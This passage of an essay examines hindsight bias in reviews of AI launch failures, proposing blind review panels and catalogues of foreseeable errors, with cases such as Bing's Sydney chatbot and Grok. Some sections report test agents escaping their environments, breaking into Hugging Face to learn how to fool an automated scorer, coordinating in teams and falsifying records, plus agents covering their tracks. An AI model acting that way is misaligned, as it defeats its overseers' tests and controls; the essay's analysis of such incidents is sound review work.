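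### A panel that doesn't know the outcome

After a failure, reviewers can get a fresh judgement from people who don't know about it. Fischhoff proposed this in a 1974 report, after Oregon's state penitentiary gave an overnight pass that spring to Carl Bowles, a convicted murderer who had been a model prisoner. Bowles fled, then kidnapped and probably murdered a couple. A local newspaper wrote that his record, "as we read it now", showed that he could not be trusted. Fischhoff suggested disguising the case, sending it to other wardens, and asking whether they would have issued the pass.

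A warden who unexpectedly receives one such file will guess that something went wrong. A panel reviewing an AI deployment should therefore read several launch files, most of them from launches that went well.

1. Someone outside the review team collects perhaps ten files from similar products, each ending on the day of approval. They remove names and anything written later, but leave in the dull and irrelevant documents.
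2. They recruit readers who do similar work and have no connection with the case, and decide by lot who will read the files blind and who will know the outcomes.
3. Each reader works alone and estimates the chance of a serious failure within a year. The question must not mention the harm that occurred.
4. The readers also write down whether they would have approved the launch, and what else they would have wanted to see. They discuss the files only afterwards.
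5. At the end, the blind readers say whether they recognised a case. The organiser sets aside the estimates of anyone who did.

In *Hindsight*, Collins describes a similar comparison by Dawson and colleagues (1988) at eight hospital conferences where doctors discussed a difficult case. Half the audience gave probabilities for five possible diagnoses before hearing the correct one, and the other half gave theirs afterwards.

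Review teams often use an easier alternative to the blind panel, called the "substitution test". Safer Care Victoria's *Cognitive bias and adverse events*, guidance from an Australian state's health safety agency, tells reviewers to ask whether someone with similar experience would have done the same thing in a similar situation. It's a good question, but reviewers already know the outcome when they answer it, and Fischhoff's students did badly at a very similar task. A blind panel instead puts the question to people with similar experience who don't know the outcome.

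### What the gap between two panels measures

Suppose an insurer supplies the heater shop's launch file and nine others from launches that went well. Ten reviewers read the files without knowing the outcomes. Another ten know every outcome but are told to estimate the risk as it looked at launch.

| Launch | Average blind estimate | Average informed estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The heater shop, which failed | 12% | 45% |
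| The nine others, on average | 10% | 6% |

The gap of 33 percentage points, a sixfold change in odds, measures how much knowing the outcome changed these reviewers' estimates for this file. A much narrower gap would be less informative because the panels are small. If individual estimates have a standard deviation of 15 points, the difference between the average estimates of two panels of ten has a standard error of about 7 points, so a gap of 8 points could easily be due to chance.

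Both panels expected about one failure in ten launches (the blind reviewers' estimates add up to 1.02 and the informed reviewers' to 0.99). The informed reviewers shifted much of the risk to the launch they knew had failed, and judged the others safer than the blind reviewers did. Without the successful launches, nobody would have noticed this shift or known that the heater shop looked only slightly riskier than its peers.

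The gap doesn't show that 12% was the correct estimate, because the blind reviewers could all have overlooked the same problem. Some of the gap may also come from good investigation, since a reviewer who knows about the poisoning will look for test questions about gas and find none.

The organiser can test for this by highlighting the list of test questions and a similar page in each of the other files, then giving all ten files to a new blind panel. If the new panel estimates the heater shop's risk at 30%, then 18 of the 33 points probably came from evidence that was available in the file. The remaining 15 points are a better estimate of hindsight bias than the full 33.

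A risk estimate alone doesn't show whether the launch was reasonable. The blind reviewers could put the risk at 12% and still refuse to approve the chatbot, because an employee had asked about safety questions and an afternoon of testing would have given her an answer. The panel therefore has to record its decision as well as its estimate.

### Asking how else it could have gone

During the review, the best-known remedy is to ask how events could have turned out differently. Each reviewer keeps the facts of the launch the same, including the tests and the unanswered email, and describes another plausible outcome. For example, the chatbot might have run for years without a question about patio heaters, or a customer might have reported the bad advice before anyone acted on it.

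In this exercise, reviewers keep the decisions fixed and ask what else could have followed from them. Microsoft's *Common traps to avoid*, part of a course on post-incident reviews, warns against a different kind of "counterfactual reasoning". Its examples are complaints about what people failed to do, such as an engineer who didn't check a configuration. A complaint like "The manager should have read the email" changes the decision and treats the accident as a given.

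Several experiments support considering how events could have turned out differently. In 1977, Slovic and Fischhoff found that people were less inclined to think they had known a scientific result all along if they had to consider how the research could have come out otherwise. Arkes, Faust and colleagues (1988), in *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias*, gave 194 neuropsychologists a case history and three possible diagnoses. Those who wrote down a reason for each diagnosis showed less bias, though still some, after learning the correct one.

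More effort to counter hindsight bias can increase it. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, in *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002), gave 79 students Fischhoff's passage about the war between the British and the Gurkhas. Some students learned who had won and then listed ways the other side could have won. All the students estimated how likely a given side was to win, and those who knew the winner had to answer as if they didn't.

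| Group | Average probability of victory |
|---|---|
| Didn't know who had won | 48.3% |
| Knew, listed no alternatives | 58.2% |
| Knew, had to list two alternatives | 54.3% |
| Knew, had to list ten alternatives | 68.0% |

The students asked to list ten other ways the war could have gone managed almost nine on average, and found it hard. Sanna and colleagues think they took this difficulty as a sign that the war could hardly have gone any other way. In *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, which used a college football game and the 2000 US presidential election, listing many alternatives no longer increased hindsight bias when people attributed the difficulty to their own lack of knowledge.

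The evidence that long lists do harm is stronger here than the evidence that short lists help. Listing two alternatives lowered the estimate by about four points compared with listing none, but the difference was not statistically significant. Each group had only about 20 students, so the pattern needs a larger test. For now, a sensible rule is for each reviewer to write only two alternatives, drawn from the records. Five reviewers would then have up to ten without anyone struggling to think of more, though nobody appears to have tested whether reading a pooled list has the same effect as writing one.

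Other advice has less evidence behind it. In a 1976 report, Fischhoff suggests asking, "Had I been told the opposite would I have believed it?", but admits there was no evidence that this worked. Lazzara, Keebler and Rogers, in *Mitigating Biases During Patient Safety Investigations*, recommend that hospital investigators consider alternative decisions in context, interview people one at a time, and occasionally ask senior staff to leave the room. They don't report testing these measures either, though the measures take little effort.

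### Counting the other warnings

After an accident, a warning like the heater shop employee's email seems to prove more than it does. Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 history of the attack on Pearl Harbor explains why. American officials had *signals*, information that correctly pointed to an attack, but these were mixed with *noise*, a mass of information that was irrelevant or pointed elsewhere. The signals became easy to pick out only once people knew where the attack had come.

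Suppose a large retailer launches a chatbot like the heater shop's, and its staff record 40 concerns beforehand, two of them about dangerous advice on gas. A customer is later poisoned. If the manager who received the concerns had time to look into five and picked them at random, she would have had only a 24% chance of picking at least one of the two about gas.

A competent manager prioritises concerns rather than picking them at random. If 34 of the concerns were about slow replies and the colour of the buttons, the two gas warnings were among only six about physical injury, and she should have read all six. Someone who doesn't know the outcome should therefore sort the concerns by how serious the harm would be, how good the evidence was, and how much it would have cost to check. Reviewers also shouldn't assume that the other 38 were false alarms, because some may describe accidents that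 haven't happened yet.

The retailer's past launches can show how well the warning predicted failure. Suppose staff raised the same concern before ten earlier launches, and one failed. That suggests a risk of about 10%, though with so few cases the true figure could plausibly range from below 1% to about 45%. The reviewers also need the failure rate for launches where nobody raised the concern.

| Earlier launches | Failed | Did not fail |
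|---|---|---|
| Staff raised the concern | 1 | 9 |
| Nobody raised it | 4 | 36 |

On these figures, launches failed 10% of the time with or without the concern, so it did not help the manager predict which launches would fail. If only one of the 40 launches without the concern had failed, launches with it would have been four times as likely to fail. People seldom make this comparison unprompted. Fischhoff's *For Those Condemned to Study the Past* observes that they concentrate on the top left-hand cell of such tables, where the sign and the event occur together, and neglect the other three.

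The reviewers should leave the new accident out of the table, because it's the reason they went looking for the concern. They should also find out what the company did about the concern in the nine launches that went well. If each of those chatbots referred questions about gas to a person, their success doesn't show that a manager could safely ignore the warning. And 10% may be enough to act on when the harm is poisoning and the test takes an afternoon.

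### Near misses and successful launches

A company that reviews only its failures can't fill in a table like that one. Fischhoff adds that concentrating on failures makes misfortune look more common than it is and gives an unbalanced picture of the people in charge. Any fallible system makes errors in both directions, so a company that never approves a bad launch is probably blocking some good ones, which a reviewer who reads only about accidents will never see.

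Near misses are the hardest to judge fairly because they feel like successes. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley argued in a 2008 paper that people who learn of a near miss may take more risk afterwards because nothing bad happened. In the study by Caplan and colleagues, anaesthesiologists were similarly lenient when the patient's injury was only temporary.

Reviewing only the failures that caused harm leaves out the more numerous failures that didn't. Suppose the retailer's chatbot gave dangerous advice about gas to three customers in November and, after a model update, to twelve in December. Only one of the fifteen, a customer in December, followed the advice and was injured. The rise in injuries from zero to one could easily be chance. The rise in dangerous answers from three to twelve is much stronger evidence that something changed, but the retailer will see it only if it counts answers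 that hurt nobody.

Reviewers should use the same form and the same blind panel for a near miss as for an accident, and read about the consequences last. They should then ask what prevented the harm. If a rule passed the customer to a trained adviser, the safeguard worked and the company should keep it. If the customer was unharmed because she decided it was too cold to fetch the heater, the company was lucky, and the finding should be as severe as if she had been poisoned.

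The company should also review some successful launches, say one in ten, chosen at random. If managers choose them, they are likely to pick the ones they are proud of.

### Objections

Blind panels are least practical for well-known incidents, which are the ones people most want reviewed. Anyone qualified to judge OpenAI's tests of July 2026 has probably heard that the agents broke into Hugging Face, and changing the names would not disguise the case. Reviewers can still use predictions made before the event, if any exist. They can also ask engineers to assess one part of the decision, such as the plan for isolating agents from each other, presented as an unrelated design.

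Reviewers who already know the outcome can measure their own bias on obscure cases and correct for it. Fischhoff proposed a similar discount in 1974, though he called it simplistic. If knowing the outcome usually multiplies a team's odds by six, its 60% estimate of how likely a famous incident was would shrink to 20%. The size of the bias varies from case to case, so the corrected figure is only a rough check. But readers ought to know if the team's criticism of the developer would no longer be justified at 20%.

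Briefings on hindsight bias don't seem to reduce it, which weakens the complaint that these procedures are excessive when a briefing would take ten minutes. In three experiments with about 320 people, reported by Fischhoff in 1976, neither urging participants to think harder nor explaining the bias and how to avoid it had any appreciable effect. A later paper reports a similar result in its title, *No Reduction in Hindsight Bias after Complete Information and Repeated Testing*. Safer Care Victoria still calls awareness the first step, which is fair if the next step is to change the procedure. A briefing may at least persuade a confident team to accept a blind panel.

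The most serious objection is that hindsight bias gives developers an excuse. After any accident, a company can say that nobody could have known and that its critics are judging it in hindsight. It may make this claim more convincing by listing everything that had to go wrong. In *Accessibility experiences and the hindsight bias*, participants who listed many thoughts about a known outcome came to see it as less likely, an effect the paper calls "it could never have happened". A report that lists 25 contributing causes might likewise make the failure seem less likely to its readers.

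Reviewers can test the claim that "nobody could have known" by asking a panel that doesn't know the outcome to estimate the risk from the pre-deployment file. An estimate of 40% would refute the claim, while 3% would give the company a real defence, provided that the file was adequate. A developer that ran no safety tests will have a file with no worrying results, so the panel's list of what it would have wanted to see matters as much as its estimate.

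Even a true claim of ignorance may not excuse the launch. Fischhoff sympathised with the warden in Oregon but still thought there was something to learn. If nobody could tell which prisoners would abscond, issuing passes was a gamble, and the state should have redesigned the programme or explained the risk to the public. Similarly, if a shop says nobody can predict what a chatbot will tell a customer about gas, it already had a reason before the launch to have a person handle gas questions.

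## Cataloguing foreseeable errors and unforced mistakes

The claim that "nobody could have known" is hard to judge for a whole launch, because people make many decisions before it and know different things each time. Reviewers can judge the decisions separately if they draw up an *error catalogue*, a list of the acts and omissions that contributed to the failure, with evidence for each.

### What goes into an entry

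The heater shop's reviewers might begin with its tests.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Act or omission | The shop tested 200 questions about deliveries and refunds and none about safety |
| Who decided | The product manager |
| Date | 20 October, 12 days before he approved the launch |
| What was known | The shop sold gas heaters, and their printed manuals warned about carbon monoxide. An employee had emailed about safety questions, but the manager may not have opened the email |
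| What could cheaply have been learned | How the chatbot answered questions about gas |
| Precedents | In August 2023, the recipe chatbot of a New Zealand supermarket, Pak'nSave, suggested a drink that would have given off chlorine gas |
| Cost of avoiding it | One afternoon for one person, with no delay to the launch |
| Contribution to the harm | Uncertain, because a short test might have missed the problem |
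| Reviewer's confidence | High that nobody tested safety questions; low that testing them would have prevented the poisoning |

Each entry has to describe something a person did or failed to do. "Weak safety culture" doesn't qualify, even if the criticism is fair, because reviewers can't date it, estimate its cost or work out what would have happened without it. If a decision was never made, the entry should name the person responsible for making it, or record that nobody was responsible.

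The date of a decision determines which facts count as known, so the developer's model update of 12 December can't count against a decision the manager made in October.

Reviewers need to check what a simple test would have revealed. In the replays described earlier, the chatbot gave a dangerous answer about once in 500 tries. A tester who asked the patio heater question 200 times would have had only a 33% chance of seeing a dangerous answer, even if the October model behaved like the January model. But comparing the converted manual with the printed one would have revealed the blank page in minutes. The skipped comparison needs its own entry, and it probably mattered more than the missing test questions.

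Reviewers need to rate separately how confident they are that an omission happened and that it made any difference. They may be sure of the first and unsure of the second, which a single rating of "medium" would hide.

### Tests for "foreseeable" and "unforced"

An error is *foreseeable* if a competent developer could have anticipated the kind of harm it caused from information that the developer had, or could easily have obtained, at the time. An error can be foreseeable even if nobody anticipated the harm, including when the developer never looked for it. A blind panel can help establish what a competent developer would have expected.

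An *unforced mistake* is a foreseeable error that could have been avoided easily and without compromising another aim. The name resembles the "unforced error" in tennis, a point that a player loses without pressure from the opponent.

Here are four invented errors by the large retailer that launched a similar chatbot.

| Error | Foreseeable? | Cheap to avoid? | Price of a competing aim? | Result |
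|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tested questions about gas safety | Yes | Yes, an afternoon | No | Unforced mistake |
| The chatbot refused to discuss gas repairs, so a customer tried one alone and burned his hand | Yes | Yes, by deleting one line | Yes, staff had written that bad repair advice would injure more people | Foreseeable, but a defensible trade-off |
| Nobody repeated the full set of 5,000 test questions after a monthly model update | Yes | No, it takes two people a week every month | No | Foreseeable, but expensive to avoid |
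| The chatbot's chime sounded like the low-battery signal of a carbon monoxide alarm, so a customer ignored a real alarm | No | Yes, by changing the sound | No | Not foreseeable |

The chime would have cost almost nothing to change, but nobody had a reason to change it. After an accident, people tend to get angry when the remedy would have been cheap, and they may forget to ask whether anyone could have known it was needed.

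The repair rule was just as easy to change, and staff knew it might leave some customers without help. They kept it because they thought the alternative was worse. A reviewer who accepts this defence should check that staff had a competing aim at the time, that the precaution conflicted with it, and that the aim justified the risk. Companies can nearly always name speed as a competing aim, but wanting to launch before a rival doesn't explain skipping an afternoon of tests that would not have delayed anything.

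For the model update, the reviewer should estimate the effort of the smallest precaution that would have worked, which may be much less than repeating every test. Suppose the retailer could have asked the updated model fifty gas questions in an hour. If the update made one answer in ten dangerous, those questions would have had a 99% chance of producing at least one dangerous answer, and skipping them was an unforced mistake. If it made one in 500 dangerous, the chance falls to about 10%, and the error stays in the "expensive to avoid" category.

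### How the description changes the answer

A failure looks more foreseeable when it is described in general terms, so critics have an incentive to describe it that way and defenders have an incentive to add detail. A reviewer can make the chime look foreseeable by describing it as "a design that distracts customers from a safety warning". The retailer's lawyer can make the untested gas questions look unforeseeable by describing the accident as "advice to run a patio heater beside an open window in January".

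Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* summarises an essay by Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, on what surprised her about the July 2026 attack. She had assumed that a few agents broke out separately, but found that about 1,200 had organised themselves into teams. She had also thought that they attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to their test, but they could already work out the answers, and most of the attackers wanted to learn about the automated scorer so that they could fool it. She was also surprised by the number of message boards, the agents' willingness to sacrifice their own tasks for the group, and their attempts to falsify records.

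Others had found the attack predictable. "None of this is conceptually new or surprising," wrote Scott Alexander in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*. He pointed out that AI systems had been cheating on tests for years and had recently become as good at hacking as the best humans, so an attack like this was a natural result. He was writing in July, before Cotra's essay, and still believed the agents were after the answers. Years of warnings had made the pattern familiar, but after the investigators reported, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz remarked that readers would have dismissed the same events, told as a story, as "too on the nose".

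Cotra and Alexander can both be right because they describe the attack at different levels of detail.

| Description of the attack | Could OpenAI have anticipated it in June 2026? | What it would have done differently |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system does something unwanted | Certainly | Nothing in particular |
| An agent breaks the rules to pass a test | Yes | Check how agents reach their answers |
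| An agent leaves its test environment and enters an outside company's systems | Yes | Strengthen the barriers and watch for breaches |
| Hundreds of agents cooperate in the attack | Much less clear | Block and monitor messages between agents |
| They attack to learn how a scorer works | Almost certainly not | Little more |

The evidence for the middle rows was public by early summer. In May, METR's study of agents inside AI companies documented agents escaping test environments and trying to cover their tracks, as The Decoder reports. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states the overall finding that agents facing hard tasks "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions" to complete them or to appear to have completed them.

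Reviewers should describe an error in just enough detail that a developer who expected it would have taken a particular precaution. "Something will go wrong" is too general, because OpenAI could not have acted on it. The agents' interest in the scorer is too specific. That interest matters a great deal to people who study model behavior, but misjudging it doesn't excuse OpenAI's weak barrier, because a barrier strong enough to contain agents looking for answers would also have contained agents looking for information about a scorer.

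Cooperation is a harder case because it calls for an extra precaution. OpenAI had intended to isolate the agents from each other, so it saw some need for that barrier, though perhaps not because it feared they would form teams. Cotra's surprise is evidence that few people expected the teams, because she had been warning about dangerous AI for years and still got the basic facts wrong after the first reports came out. But she was describing what she assumed in late July, not a forecast she had made in June, and she was an outsider. OpenAI's staff may have had better clues, since related behaviour had begun in May.

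Reviewers should describe each error before anyone rates it. If making the description slightly broader or narrower changes the rating, the catalogue should include both versions.

### Kinds of harm in law

Judges have faced the same problem in negligence cases. In 1951, the ship *Wagon Mound* spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour. Welders at a nearby dock accidentally set it alight, and the fire damaged the dock. The Privy Council in London, which then heard appeals from Australia, decided in 1961 that the ship's operator did not have to pay for the fire damage. The operator could have foreseen that oil would foul the dock, but the trial judge had found that the operator could not have been expected to know the oil would burn on water. Since then, English courts have generally asked whether the *kind* of harm was foreseeable.

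How the harm came about matters less. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen in Edinburgh left paraffin lamps around an open manhole. An eight-year-old boy knocked one in, causing an explosion that burned him badly. The House of Lords found it enough that anyone could have predicted a child might burn himself on a lamp, even though nobody would have predicted an explosion.

Yet a year later, in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing*, a factory worker lost. A cover had slipped into a bath of molten chemicals, and a minute or two later the liquid erupted and burned him. The Court of Appeal accepted that a splash was foreseeable but treated an eruption as a different kind of event. Both victims had been burned by a hazard that somebody had left unsafe. The outcomes differed because the judges described the boy's injury broadly and the worker's narrowly, so the rule reduces the description problem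 but doesn't solve it.

The Privy Council considered the *Wagon Mound* fire again in 1966, in a case brought by the owners of two damaged ships. This time, the evidence showed that the ship's engineer should have recognised a small but real risk of fire. The judges said that a reasonable person would ignore such a risk only for a good reason, such as the expense of removing it. Stopping the oil spill would have cost nothing, so the operator was liable. This test is very close to the one for an unforced mistake. The Privy Council found the fire foreseeable in this case but not in the earlier one because the evidence was different.

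The EU AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to assess the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well as of intended use. It defines such misuse as use outside the system's intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. After people typed cleaning products into Pak'nSave's recipe chatbot, the company complained that a few customers had used it inappropriately. The Act's high-risk rules would probably not cover a recipe chatbot, but a reviewer who borrowed its definition would reject this excuse, because people have long tried to make chatbots say something absurd.

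### Bing Chat

In 2016, Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter, where users provoked it and it soon began posting racist and sexist messages. Microsoft took it offline in less than 24 hours, according to Semafor. *You are irrelevant and doomed* (Mollman, 2023) reports that Kevin Scott, the company's chief technology officer, later described Tay as a catalysing event that had convinced Microsoft to solve such problems before it tried again.

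In late 2020, Microsoft began testing a chatbot code-named Sydney in India. On 23 November 2022, a user complained on Microsoft's support forum that Sydney had turned rude and written, "You are irrelevant and doomed." Mollman could not confirm that the quoted replies were genuine, but they resemble ones other people received later. Another user wrote there that Microsoft should remove the chatbot or fix it completely. The customer service representative who answered did not seem to know what the users were talking about.

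Microsoft announced the new Bing, with a chatbot built on Sydney, on 7 February 2023. *Notes from Bing Chat* (Willison, 2024) lists what followed. By 10 February, users had tricked the chatbot into revealing its instructions, and on 16 February the *New York Times* published a conversation in which it declared its love for a reporter. The chatbot also insulted and threatened several users. On 17 February, Microsoft limited users to five turns per conversation and fifty turns a day.

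Microsoft's executives said the behaviour had surprised them. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran its web services, wrote that a year of use in several markets had produced "literally zero negative feedback of this type". According to Semafor, he later conceded that the team seemed to have overlooked some complaints. Scott may have been right that such behaviour "would be impossible to discover in the lab", but the test in India took place outside one. Members of the public had apparently found the behaviour eleven weeks before the launch, on a website that Microsoft ran.

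Critics soon drew up their own lists of mistakes. Gary Marcus, a sceptic of the industry, accused Microsoft of going ahead although it knew about the problem in November. Mowshowitz, in *AI #1*, blamed a rush to launch only two and a half months after ChatGPT, and quoted the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who found it "utterly bizarre" that Microsoft had removed ChatGPT's guardrails. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* concluded that the company had been either ignorant of the chatbot's behaviour or negligent in releasing it, though it could have been ignorant because it neglected to look.

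In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said he had been told that Microsoft ran the India test without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI, and that the board did nothing to stop the wider release after hearing that Bing was behaving strangely.

| Alleged error | Classification | What outsiders still don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft missed the complaints from India | Foreseeable, probably unforced | How many people complained, out of how many users, and who read the complaints |
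| It launched without a limit on long conversations | Foreseeable, possibly unforced | Whether it tested long conversations or considered a limit |
| It let users trick the chatbot into revealing its instructions | Foreseeable, but not cheap to avoid | Which defences it tried |
| It launched too early | Foreseeable trade-off, possibly not defensible | What the launch file says about the risks |
| It removed ChatGPT's guardrails | Too little evidence | Whether the Bing model ever had them |
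| It tested in India without the joint board's approval | Too little evidence | Whether a review would have changed anything |

Semafor's reporter thought executives could be forgiven for not reading a few complaints on a forum. She was less forgiving of their failure to expect trouble, because Tay and other chatbots had shown what happens when users provoke one. Her first point is fair to executives, but somebody on the team should have been collecting complaints, since the purpose of the test was to learn from users. Searching the company's forum for "Sydney" would have taken minutes. A single complaint couldn't show how serious the problem was, especially as the user had been aggressive too, but it was enough to justify spending an afternoon arguing with the chatbot to test it.

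Microsoft should have learned from Tay to test the chatbot on hostile users, but very long conversations, which it partly blamed for Bing's behaviour, had not been Tay's problem. The complaint from India was a better clue. Microsoft limited the length of conversations ten days after the announcement, so the limit was quick to build. It made the product less useful, because people doing research lost their place after five turns, and Microsoft soon began to relax it. If the launch file showed that staff had considered a limit and rejected it for that reason, the decision might count as a trade-off, but no such document is public.

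Microsoft could have expected the prompt injection attacks, because Willison had named this kind of attack in September 2022, five months before the launch. But nobody had a reliable defence, and the revealed instructions did little harm.

Microsoft had a competing aim in launching early. *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes Microsoft vice president Yusuf Mehdi telling Axios that February, "You can't build the perfect product in a lab." That's a reasonable argument for releasing a product to a limited group, as Microsoft did, but it doesn't justify ignoring the results of an earlier public test. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that researchers, engineers and policy experts had studied the possible harms together before the release. But the *Wall Street Journal* reported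 in June 2023 that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against rushing to use its technology without training it more. If Microsoft's own files confirm that warning, the case for an unforced mistake becomes much stronger.

Narayanan assumed that Microsoft had removed guardrails from the Bing model. Others guessed at the time that the model had never had ChatGPT's training in polite conversation. Removing a working safeguard and failing to build one are different errors with different consequences, so a reviewer shouldn't choose between them without evidence.

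**The joint board.** Microsoft's account of the India test has changed. In 2024, its spokesman Frank Shaw said the test had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, according to a *New York Times* article republished by the NZ Herald. A copy on The Lowdown Blog (2024) says instead that Shaw "initially" denied the claims, so Microsoft may have corrected itself that year. But Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet, reports that Microsoft confirmed the use of GPT-4 only after the *New Yorker* published an investigation in 2026. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book by the reporter Keach Hagey, also describes a GPT-4 test in India without the board's approval. Microsoft has stated that the board's review process dates from 2021 and that the companies used it for GPT-4, which could be true even if they skipped it for the India test.

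Nobody outside the companies can say which model insulted the user in November 2022. Microsoft confirmed that the February product ran on GPT-4 (Fortune, 2023). If an older model wrote the insults, they were a weaker warning about the launch. It's also unclear whether a board looking for major risks would have cared about a rude chatbot.

Semafor also criticised Microsoft for initially not disclosing the India test. The nondisclosure may well have been wrong, but it did not cause the chatbot's insults, so it belongs in a separate list of failures in the response to the incident.

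### Grok in July 2025

xAI was more specific about what had gone wrong when its Grok chatbot posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler on X on 8 July 2025. Four days later, the company apologised and explained that an update late on 7 July had brought old instructions back into use for 16 hours. By testing the instructions, it had identified the lines responsible. These told Grok not to worry about offending people who are politically correct, to match the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply in an engaging, human way. As a result, xAI said, Grok had echoed extremist posts.

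In this explanation, xAI concedes that it had left discarded instructions where an update could revive them, and that the update went live without a check that caught the change. Both look like unforced mistakes. Software engineers have long known the danger of leaving dead code in a live system, and xAI didn't claim to be pursuing any competing aim. After Grok's posts about South Africa in May, the company had also promised stricter review of changes to Grok's instructions and a monitoring team that would work around the clock. The response still took sixteen hours, which is a long time for a team like that.

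xAI conceded much less about who wrote the instructions in the first place, and whether anybody had tested them on extremist posts when they were new. It stressed that the fault was independent of the underlying language model, but the same lines might have had little effect on a model with different training. A reviewer could fill in the act, the date and the contribution to the harm from xAI's statement, but would have to leave "who decided" and "what was known" blank.

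### Finding precedents

A similar earlier incident strengthens the case that an error was foreseeable, and several databases now collect such incidents. People submit and edit reports for the AI Incident Database, which includes Tay, mostly from the news, while the OECD's incident monitor finds news stories automatically. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is narrower, covering 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. METR scores each case for deception and for "overreach", meaning how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task. Twenty-five cases involve both.

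Reviewers should check when a case became public, because developers can't learn from an undisclosed incident. The complaint about Sydney was available to Microsoft in November 2022, but other companies could only learn from it in February 2023, when Ben Schmidt, who worked at a data company, drew attention to it.

All these collections depend on what people choose to report. METR took 24 of its 44 cases from public documents, 21 from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic may account for so many because it publishes more, so the count doesn't show that its agents behave worst. Two more cases came from companies that wished to stay anonymous. METR chose the other 18 because they looked interesting in a quick review of its own tests, where it had found more than 100 successful cheats. The collection can therefore show that something has happened,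 but not how often.

METR warns that companies may have failed to report, or even to notice, much worse incidents. No agent in the 44 cases effectively disabled its monitors or erased evidence from the logs, but incidents of that kind would also be the least likely to reach a database. Another weakness is that a copy of Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the cases within each level of severity, even though seven of them came from Anthropic's report on that same model.

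So a developer can't defend itself merely by showing that no database had a similar case, and critics who find one don't prove much if they searched with the accident in mind. Someone who looks for "chatbot", "gas" and "poisoning" will quickly find Pak'nSave's chlorine drink, but the heater shop's manager would have had no reason to choose those words in October. A fairer method is to give the product description to someone who doesn't know what happened, let them search for an hour, and list what comes up. If the chlorine drink appears near the top of a search for "shop chatbot", the manager could easily have found it. If it doesn't appear within the hour, the catalogue shouldn't list it as a warning he missed.

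## Tired reviewers and lists that stop too early

A list of errors can be accurate in every entry and still mislead readers who assume it is complete. "Exhaustion bias" is a convenient name for this distortion, but not an established one. O'Reilly Media's *The Human Side of Postmortems* (2013), a short book on how people reason during and after outages, lists hindsight, outcome and availability bias, but treats exhaustion as a physical condition rather than a bias.

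Tired reviewers may overlook evidence that is in front of them. Reviewers may also stop searching because of a deadline or a budget, whether or not they have found the causes. Either problem can occur without the other, and they need different remedies.

### Stopping at a familiar cause

The causes of an accident go back indefinitely, so somebody has to decide where to stop tracing them. The heater shop's chatbot received a manual without its warning page because the contractor's software couldn't read scans, and the contractor had perhaps bought that software because it was cheap.

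Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, argued in 1990 that investigators tend to stop at a cause that looks familiar and has a known cure. In *Event analysis and the problem of causality*, he calls this a "pragmatic stop-rule". The stopping point also depends on the purpose of the investigation. Someone looking for a culprit will stop at a person who could have acted differently, while someone trying to prevent a repetition will stop at something the organisation can change.

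The rule is often sensible, because tracing causes that nobody can do anything about wastes time. But it steers reviewers toward causes they have seen before. With a chatbot, the easiest known fix is usually to edit the system prompt, so I expect many reviews to end there. xAI's explanation of Grok's antisemitic posts ended at a few lines of instructions, which the company could delete. That explanation may be correct, but it doesn't account for why the model followed those lines to such an extreme.

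There is some evidence that investigators work this way. Lundberg and colleagues (2010), in *What you find is not always what you fix*, interviewed 22 accident investigators in Sweden and found that many investigations stopped at causes for which a remedy was already available.

The method can also limit the search for causes. Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009), in *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, examined eight accident investigation manuals. All eight were based on the assumption that accidents result from chains of causes that combine, and they generally told investigators to consider people, technology, organisation and information. The paper concludes that the causes an investigation finds reflect the assumptions of its manual, and that these causes typically become the list of things to fix.

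Manuals describe what investigators are supposed to do, and a good investigator may ignore them. Still, three methods led to three different recommendations for the heater accident. A company's reviews will rarely find problems with training data if its incident form has no box for them.

### People barely notice missing causes

Readers could in principle protect themselves by asking what a list leaves out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested how well people do this. They gave volunteers a fault tree of reasons why a car might fail to start, and asked how many of every 100 failures each branch would account for. Some volunteers saw the full tree of seven branches, while others saw a version with three branches removed.

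| Branch | Full tree | Three branches removed |
|---|---|---|
| Battery charge | 26.4 | 43.2 |
| Starting system | 19.5 | – |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | – |
| Other engine problems | 7.6 | 11.6 |
| Mischief or vandalism | 5.1 | – |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 |

The three missing branches accounted for 39 failures in every 100. Participants who noticed the gap should have moved those 39 to "all other problems", raising it from 7.8 to 46.8. Participants raised it to only 14.0 and spread most of the missing failures over the branches they could see. When the researchers removed the battery, fuel and other engine branches instead, "all other problems" should have reached 61.1 but reached only 22.7.

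Experienced mechanics did better, but they too raised the category only about half as much as they should have. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still didn't adjust fully.

The volunteers may have reasonably assumed that the diagram included the main causes, because a diagram from a team of researchers looks authoritative. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this explanation and two others: that missing causes are hard to call to mind, and that people are unsure what each category covers. The same assumption could mislead readers of an error catalogue. A report from a respected investigator also looks authoritative, and its readers will know even less than a car owner does about what belongs on the list.

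The volunteers in the experiment were judging somebody else's list, so the results apply more to people who read a list than to people who compile one. But reviewers also become readers of their own list as soon as they have a draft.

### Does tiredness make reviewers miss things?

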